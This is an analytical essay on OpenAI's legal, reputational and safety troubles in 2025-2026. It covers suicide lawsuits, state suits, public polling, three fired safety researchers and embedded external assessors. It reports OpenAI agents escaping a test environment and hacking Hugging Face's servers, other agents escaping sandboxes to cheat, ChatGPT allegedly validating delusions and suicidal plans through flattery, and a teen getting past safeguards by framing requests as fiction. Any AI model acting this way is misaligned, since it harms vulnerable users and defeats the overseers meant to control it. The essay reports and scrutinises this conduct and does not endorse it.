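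OpenAI answered in court on November 25, 2025, that Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. OpenAI added that he got around its warnings by pretending to be inventing a character, and that using ChatGPT for self-harm broke its terms of use. By then it had introduced parental controls. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised to start with the facts and make its case respectfully.

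The hundred referrals don't resolve the Raines' main complaint, that ChatGPT directed their son to help but also gave him information he should not have had. The point about the terms of use is weaker still, since the safeguards were meant to protect suicidal teenagers. OpenAI's best argument is about causation, because the Raines have to connect their son's death to ChatGPT, and his earlier suicidal thoughts make that harder to prove.

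### The private suits that followed

On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco coordinated 13 California cases, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The suits came from four counties, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs. Coordination doesn't decide who is right, but it lets one court handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, above all whether GPT-4o is a defective product.

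The proceeding has kept growing. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported this in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* and thought the litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on October 14, including one about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father, Charbel, believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on December 1, Charbel said that "flourishing" and its Greek equivalent, "eudaimonia", came up 32 times in three sessions. The families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

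Some suits are about people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, which allegedly fed his delusions. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal case was too similar to the state case, but in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue in parallel because the state case might not settle everything (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). He did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame.

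Two mass shootings raise the question of when OpenAI should warn the police. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On April 29 victims' families filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" before the attack but had not told the authorities (Michigan Public (2026)). British Columbia sued the company in September.

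The other case concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

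That defense will be harder to use over Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had flagged the account. But many users write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel. If OpenAI reported every flagged account, it would give the police many private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. Present-harm critics have opposed that kind of surveillance for years.

In another suit, filed in California in October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. They say this amounted to practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

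These cases can't show how often ChatGPT does harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users, or 1.2 million people, talked to the chatbot about suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide whatever a chatbot told them, and it may have persuaded others to get help. Finding out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides would require comparing similar people who did and didn't use it. The families can win without that comparison, because a product that helps most of its users can still have a defect that kills a few.

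### Florida and eight other states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County, also names Altman as a defendant. The state claims that the company knowingly released a risky product and hid the dangers (PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026)). It wants civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data about children under 13 without their parents' consent. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that Altman and ChatGPT had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids" (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026)).

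On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not.

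This charge is probably easier to prove than the Raines'. A state that sues over deception generally has to show that a company made misleading claims, not that its product caused a particular death. The states still allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The day before, a mother had filed a proposed class action in federal court over children's data.

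The states' complaints cover much more than harm to children. They cite a July 2026 incident in which one of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. The states also cite OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had promised for safety research, which had angered the Superalignment team, as evidence that the company only pretended to be safe. Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)). Some of the states want the courts to restrict work on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that it is aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)).

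The attorneys general therefore put the AI safety community's central fear into the same complaints as harm to teenagers. Their motive may have been partly tactical, since lawyers use whatever makes a defendant look reckless. A consumer case in state court is also an odd place to decide whether an AI may improve itself. But they evidently didn't think that raising a future catastrophe would distract a judge from a child's death.

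Flattery is a concern in both the lawsuits and AI safety research. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that users would depend on it and spend more time with it. Safety researchers treat flattery as a form of misalignment that training can produce by accident, and that OpenAI may not have known how to prevent. A teenager whose delusions the chatbot confirms is in the same danger whether or not the company intended the flattery.

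OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wants rules for the whole industry, not just one company. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may have happened before then. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they did. On the agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

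Similar claims, including Florida's, are now before nine state courts, and the eight newest cases have barely begun. The states are following a plan that worked against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over harm to young users of its social networks. But 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. Platformer's report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general in the newest cases against OpenAI are Republicans.

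### Opinions of OpenAI and its rivals

Republican voters like OpenAI better than Democratic voters do, even though those seven Republicans are suing it. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible brands in America. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. OpenAI ranked 68th of 100 that year. Anthropic ranked 15th, with a one-point gap between the parties.

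Axios suggests that President Trump's support for AI may have reassured Republicans, while younger voters, who lean left, fear for their jobs. OpenAI's politics may also matter. Its president had given millions to a pro-Trump committee, and the Pentagon agreement had set off the 2026 boycott, though the poll can't separate these causes. Anthropic's small gap is more surprising, because the Trump administration had publicly attacked the company that year. Perhaps most people who rated it had not followed the dispute, or some Republicans also disliked mass surveillance.

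YouGov asks more simply whether people have heard of a brand and like it. In May 2025, 75% of Americans knew of OpenAI, 35% liked it, 19% disliked it and 21% were neutral. These ratings predate the Raine suit and the Pentagon agreement, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current opinion.

The polling company Morning Consult offers a better comparison between companies. It asks American adults whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing" a lot, some, not much or not at all; "don't know" is also an option. It surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. The figures below, for March and April 2026, come from Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*. The first column combines "a lot" and "some", and the last leaves out people with no opinion.

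| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |

OpenAI's net trust (trust minus distrust) was 9 points, about the same as Meta AI's and Anthropic's, at 8 each, and far below Gemini's 23. Anthropic's score was low mainly because few people had heard enough about it to have a view, whereas almost everyone who distrusted Meta AI probably knew Meta from Facebook. People with an opinion trusted Anthropic somewhat more than OpenAI. This fits the Axios Harris ranking, though the difference there is much larger.

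OpenAI's net trust fell by only 2.2 points in the year to April 2026, even though that year included the Raine suit and the boycott. That drop could be chance even if Morning Consult surveyed 5,000 people about OpenAI, its largest monthly sample, in both of the months compared. Over the same year, Meta AI lost 5 points, xAI lost 5.5, Anthropic gained 1.4 and Gemini gained 6. The events that convinced activists and safety researchers that OpenAI could not be trusted seem to have had little effect on the wider public.

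Laughlin also calls AI one of the most distrusted industries that Morning Consult tracks, tenth of 198. This is consistent with net trust above zero, because most brands, including many that rank near the bottom, are trusted by more people than distrust them. Among people who know them, OpenAI, Meta AI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, are all among the 55 most distrusted of about 3,200 brands.

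Opinion is much warmer outside the English-speaking countries, so protests in San Francisco and lawsuits in American courts are a poor guide to how most of the world sees ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product. Its net trust was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India and 22 in Germany, but 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada, the lowest of 28 countries. Of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives the change over the year, net trust rose in 12 and fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. The Tumbler Ridge shooting may not explain Canada's drop of 3.1 points, because Australia dropped by 6.5 and no such case made the news there in the same way.

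### Opinions of AI in general

People can dislike AI without having any view of OpenAI, and polls about AI itself get different results. An NBC News poll of registered voters in March 2026 found that 26% had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. Two months later, Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults, "In general, do you feel positively or negatively about AI?" and found that 37% were positive, 37% negative and 26% neither.

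The gap is too large to be chance. Opinion is unlikely to have improved that much in two months, since Morning Consult's own figures had been getting worse (in August 2025, 44% were positive and 27% negative). One poll covered adults and the other only registered voters, and pollsters who recruit people in different ways often reach different people. Neither result alone is a reliable measure of how Americans feel about AI, but both suggest that the public is not enthusiastic.

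Wording matters even within one survey. On the same day in May, Morning Consult asked how much people trusted AI in general, and 15% said "a lot", 22% "some", 27% "a little" and 36% "not at all". Laughlin adds the last two together and reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI. But someone who trusts AI a little has not said that they distrust it, and the question had no "don't know" option. The change over time is more informative because the wording stayed the same. The share answering "not at all" rose from 27% the previous August to 36% in May.

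The Axios Harris poll was more positive, with 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats saying their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. But people sometimes misremember what they used to think, and these figures don't count those whose opinion got worse. Morning Consult measures change more reliably by asking a new sample the same question each year.

Republicans are again the more trusting party. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands fell among Democrats from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, but stayed near 18 among Republicans. The gap by income is even wider. When Morning Consult asked who could be relied on to use AI responsibly, adults earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22. Higher earners may have more to gain from AI at work, or more confidence that a large company will treat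 them properly.

### Which harms people rank highest

Morning Consult also showed people 16 critical statements about American AI companies and asked which they agreed with. These are eight of them, slightly shortened:

| Statement | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| People have used their products to spread misinformation or fake content | 39% |
| Their products threaten people's jobs | 38% |
| They collect and misuse personal data | 33% |
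| People are developing unhealthy relationships with their products | 31% |
| Their products serve, or will serve, mass surveillance | 30% |
| They waste resources such as electricity and water | 29% |
| Their products threaten the broader economy | 20% |
| There is a real risk that their products will end human civilization | 20% |

Many more people agree with the statements about existing harms than with the one about extinction. This matches the headline experiments at the University of Zurich, in which people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes. But the statements about existing harms are also easier to accept. Anyone who has seen one fake video can agree that people use AI to spread fake content, whereas agreeing with the last statement means accepting a risk to everyone alive. Even so, as many people see AI as a danger to civilization as see it as a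 danger to the economy.

Either kind of critic could agree with some of the other statements. A third of people agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, and 31% agreed that they are moving too fast. Someone who thinks OpenAI is moving too fast might be worried about superintelligence, or about a chatbot released without testing how it affects lonely teenagers.

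The order was different when Morning Consult asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on 11 areas of life over the next five years. People were most pessimistic about privacy, where negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 24 points. Next came democracy and elections (16 points), children (14) and energy prices (13). Job opportunities "for people like you" ranked sixth, at 8 points, although "people's jobs" had been second on the other list. Many people may expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own. Morning Consult did not include extinction among the 11 areas.

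An open question usually produces a lower figure for extinction than a list does. In the 2024 survey that asked AI researchers for their single greatest worry, only 3.4% named existential risk. That figure can't be compared directly with the 20%, because researchers are a different group from the public. Still, a campaigner could make people seem more or less worried about extinction by choosing whether to offer a list or ask for a single worry.

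In the Axios Harris poll, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials. Young adults are also wary of ChatGPT. Its net trust among Americans aged 18 to 29 was about 13 points, half the figure for those aged 30 to 44. Only people aged 65 and over trusted it less, at about 10 points.

### Using ChatGPT without trusting OpenAI

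The share of Americans who say they use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average trust in AI brands also rose for a while, but fell after October 2025. States suing OpenAI say ChatGPT has nearly half the American chatbot market, so many of its users presumably have doubts about the company.

One reason is that people judge a product separately from its maker. ChatGPT's net trust in the United States was 18 points, compared with 9 for OpenAI. Users can tell whether ChatGPT has shortened an email well, but they can't see how OpenAI tests its next model or what it does with their conversations. In polling, 12% of people agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, while 31% agreed that the companies make information easier to find.

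People also have more confidence in themselves than in the companies. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the net score was +16 for "yourself", −14 for AI companies and −28 for the federal government. Most people presumably don't think they would take a chatbot's word on a dose of medicine, but some of the plaintiffs' relatives may have thought the same about themselves.

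Trust can also depend on the task. When asked which of several views was closest to their own, 29% of adults chose trusting AI "for only select tasks" and adopting it slowly, more than chose any other answer. Someone with that view might use ChatGPT every day for recipes and spreadsheets but never ask it about their health. They would be counted among the enthusiasts in a poll about usage, but might be counted among the skeptics in a poll about trust.

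The benefits are also private, while many of the harms fall on everyone. People expected AI to be good for health care and their own daily lives over the next five years, but bad for democracy and children. A student who gave up ChatGPT would lose an hour of homework help that evening and do nothing noticeable for democracy. This makes a boycott harder to organize, and it means that OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users are weak evidence that the public approves of its behavior.

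## The firing of three safety researchers in 2026, and how OpenAI compares with its rivals

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, including its technical contact with an outside investigator, and did not say publicly exactly what they had done. ChatGPT users can't see how OpenAI tests its next model, so they depend on the company's safety staff, and on the few outsiders it lets in, to notice problems and speak up.

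In July 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Two of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR. Anyone in that job has to give investigators what they need while protecting the employer's secrets, and people can disagree in good faith about what to share.

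### Three dismissals and the reasons for them

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 8 the researchers published a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company replied on X the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

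Each of the three described the reason differently. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, in a conversation and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did.

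Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a person or another program can read it and catch, for example, an agent planning to use a stolen password. If a model can reason without writing anything down, the monitor has much less to examine. The researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to "remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

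These accounts conflict with OpenAI's less than they seem to. "Handling sensitive information" could describe opening an executive's mailbox, sending METR a document, or discussing monitoring research with another company. The two sides may agree about much of what happened but disagree about whether the researchers had permission, and whether OpenAI would have fired someone for the same thing if their work had been less awkward for the company.

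OpenAI could clear up some of this. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a record of the request, though it wouldn't show whether she opened the mailbox afterward. OpenAI could also compare Korbak's messages to METR with any instructions he had. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not list them or connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

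OpenAI publicly accused three named people of a breach of trust but would not specify the charges, so they could not answer them. Companies do have ordinary reasons for keeping personnel files private, including the risk of a lawsuit. But OpenAI's use of exit agreements to silence departing staff, which came out in 2024, also makes it harder to take the company's word. The researchers, too, have strong reason to describe their own conduct favorably. The firings and the jobs the three held are well documented, but the motive is not, because nearly all the public evidence about it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

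### What colleagues and METR made of it

The researchers were also responding to what they called "various versions of events circulating" among OpenAI's staff. They denied telling The Information about concerns over monitoring Astra, OpenAI's latest model. The publication had reported those concerns on September 1. They said the firings were making colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang urged employees to take a stand, and warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

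It is hard to know how many employees were frightened, because the claim comes from former employees, and frightened staff would be unlikely to confirm it in public. Open criticism of OpenAI had not always led to dismissal. Joshua Achiam attacked its subpoenas of nonprofits in 2025 and kept his job. But Achiam was giving an opinion about a lawsuit. Korbak's work involved passing technical information to outsiders, and an employee who misjudges a rule while doing that can more easily be accused of breaking it.

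More specifically, the three feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, or to give outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI and METR continued their relationship, signing a new agreement in November. The signing alone does not show how much access METR and the other outsiders would get.

### Four outside assessors

On September 12, a few weeks before the firings, Sam Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with "employee-like access". Anthropic had just made a similar pledge.

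Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for such access later that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers had often received a model only when it was finished, shortly before its public release, and by then the company might have been using it internally for months. Apollo argued that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on the company, and a tester who has only the model can't check, for instance, whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model is running.

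On November 16 OpenAI named four organizations that would send people to work on its premises, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
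| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

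OpenAI can ask the assessors to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had said in September it wanted time to fix what assessors found before they published it. Waiting is sensible if an assessor discovers a flaw that hackers could exploit, but when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, a delay mostly gives the company time to prepare its reply.

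Apollo negotiated some protection against misuse of these powers. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions. The rules about conversations are stricter. If an engineer mentioned to Apollo's team that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it another way, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

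OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. When anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Clear rules have some merit, since Korbak might have been better off with them. But an employee who has watched OpenAI fire its METR contact now can't raise a safety concern with Apollo without the company knowing.

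The most serious restriction is that Transluce may publish results only about models that OpenAI has released. Under the terms Transluce published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and will read that model's raw reasoning. The Decoder reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal ones. If Transluce found that a similar model was prone to the same behavior, it could not tell the public.

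Transluce could tell the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will get the unredacted report. It can also bring the committee disputes over access. This is a real safeguard because the committee can stop a release. But the committee's membership overlaps with the company's board, so an assessor who thinks the company is hiding something would be appealing largely to people who help run it.

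### Did the terms satisfy the critics?

The assessors mostly lacked the access an employee would have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR that their access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee under those conditions. Transluce, one of the four, agreed that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

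Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was more welcoming in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thought OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible partners for valuable work, but that the program plainly fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the program as meeting commitments under the White House Accord, which he found plausible, but did not mention the stronger promise of September 12. He took this omission as a sign that the company was backing away from that promise. He reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also doubted Goodfire's independence, because its assignment looked to him much like contract work for OpenAI.

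OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

Apollo's position shows how hard it is for an evaluator to hold out for better terms. In September it wrote that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, it warned that without the necessary access, resources and influence over decisions, such programs "may not amount to much". Seven weeks later it accepted less than it had asked for. That was probably reasonable, since six people will learn more from four months inside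 OpenAI than they would from outside, and a group that refuses can easily be replaced by one that doesn't object. But an assessor's willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that the terms are good.

The researchers' second fear came partly true, because outsiders got less access than Altman had promised. Nothing public shows that OpenAI used the firings to justify limiting access. It was already setting out conditions for assessors before it dismissed anyone, and some of the new access goes beyond what evaluators had before. Better evidence should come in 2027. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a fuller assessment early that year.

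### The case that OpenAI is worse than its rivals

People who single out OpenAI usually complain about its honesty. The company has a long record of delivering less than it promised. Four directors dismissed Altman because they no longer believed him, the Superalignment team did not get the computing power it was promised, and Altman announced the Pentagon agreement only hours after publicly backing Anthropic's position. These critics see the pledge of employee-like access as another example, and OpenAI fired three people who worked on exactly the subjects where it had promised openness.

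In October 2026, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded partly over disagreements about safety, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. These terms are clearly better than those OpenAI offered a month later, although Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights.

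The improvement was recent. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) began under older rules, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but until that autumn METR's freedom to criticize Anthropic also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

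### The case that all the leading developers share the fault

The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents was unusually public, but other companies' agents have misbehaved too. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. In November METR also reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up its development of new models. This alarmed people who fear that AI will soon build its own successors with little human involvement.

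The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on their practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five other companies, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

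These grades don't support the idea that OpenAI is far worse than Anthropic. OpenAI had risen from a C in July 2025, when the institute credited it as the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. But graders work largely from documents and companies' answers to questions, so a good written policy earns credit whether or not employees trust it. The December edition also came out ten months before the firings and seven months before the Hugging Face disclosure, so it can't reflect either. The institute is not on good terms with OpenAI, which subpoenaed it in 2025, but that would be a reason to expect harsher grades.

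Anthropic soon faced criticism too, despite its good reputation. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited its February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. By November 24, the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

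A group this mixed can't all have signed for the same reasons. An accelerationist may mainly want to expose the apparent hypocrisy of a company that asks for regulation, while a safety researcher may think Anthropic is helping to cause the catastrophe it warns about. Someone could also sign the statement and still think OpenAI is worse, because the statement doesn't compare companies. Tegmark could do so without contradicting his own institute's index, since the company with the best grades may still be unsafe.

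The ranking matters even less to critics focused on present harms. Their complaints about OpenAI's training data also apply to its competitors. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. A company could give METR access to its offices and Slack and still not tell novelists whether it had used their work.

### Weighing the two views

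OpenAI's faults are also better documented than its rivals'. Elon Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI executives testify under oath and put their private messages in front of a jury, and no case has done the same to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Because ChatGPT is so well known, reporters look harder at OpenAI and its former staff have a larger audience. If every company's internal memos became public, some of the difference between OpenAI and its rivals might disappear.

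Even allowing for this, there is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's promises have been less reliable than Anthropic's. Within weeks of each other, both companies made much the same pledge about the terms for outside assessors, and Anthropic came closer to keeping it. There is much less evidence that OpenAI's models are more dangerous. Agents from several companies have got around their restrictions, and the experts who graded the companies thought none had an adequate plan for controlling much stronger AI.

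How much the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic matters depends on what someone is deciding. A researcher choosing an employer or a subscriber choosing a chatbot has reason to care about it. A legislator has less reason to, because according to the race argument, even a company that keeps its word will cut corners when a rival is close behind, and a law that bound only OpenAI would leave its rivals free to cut corners.
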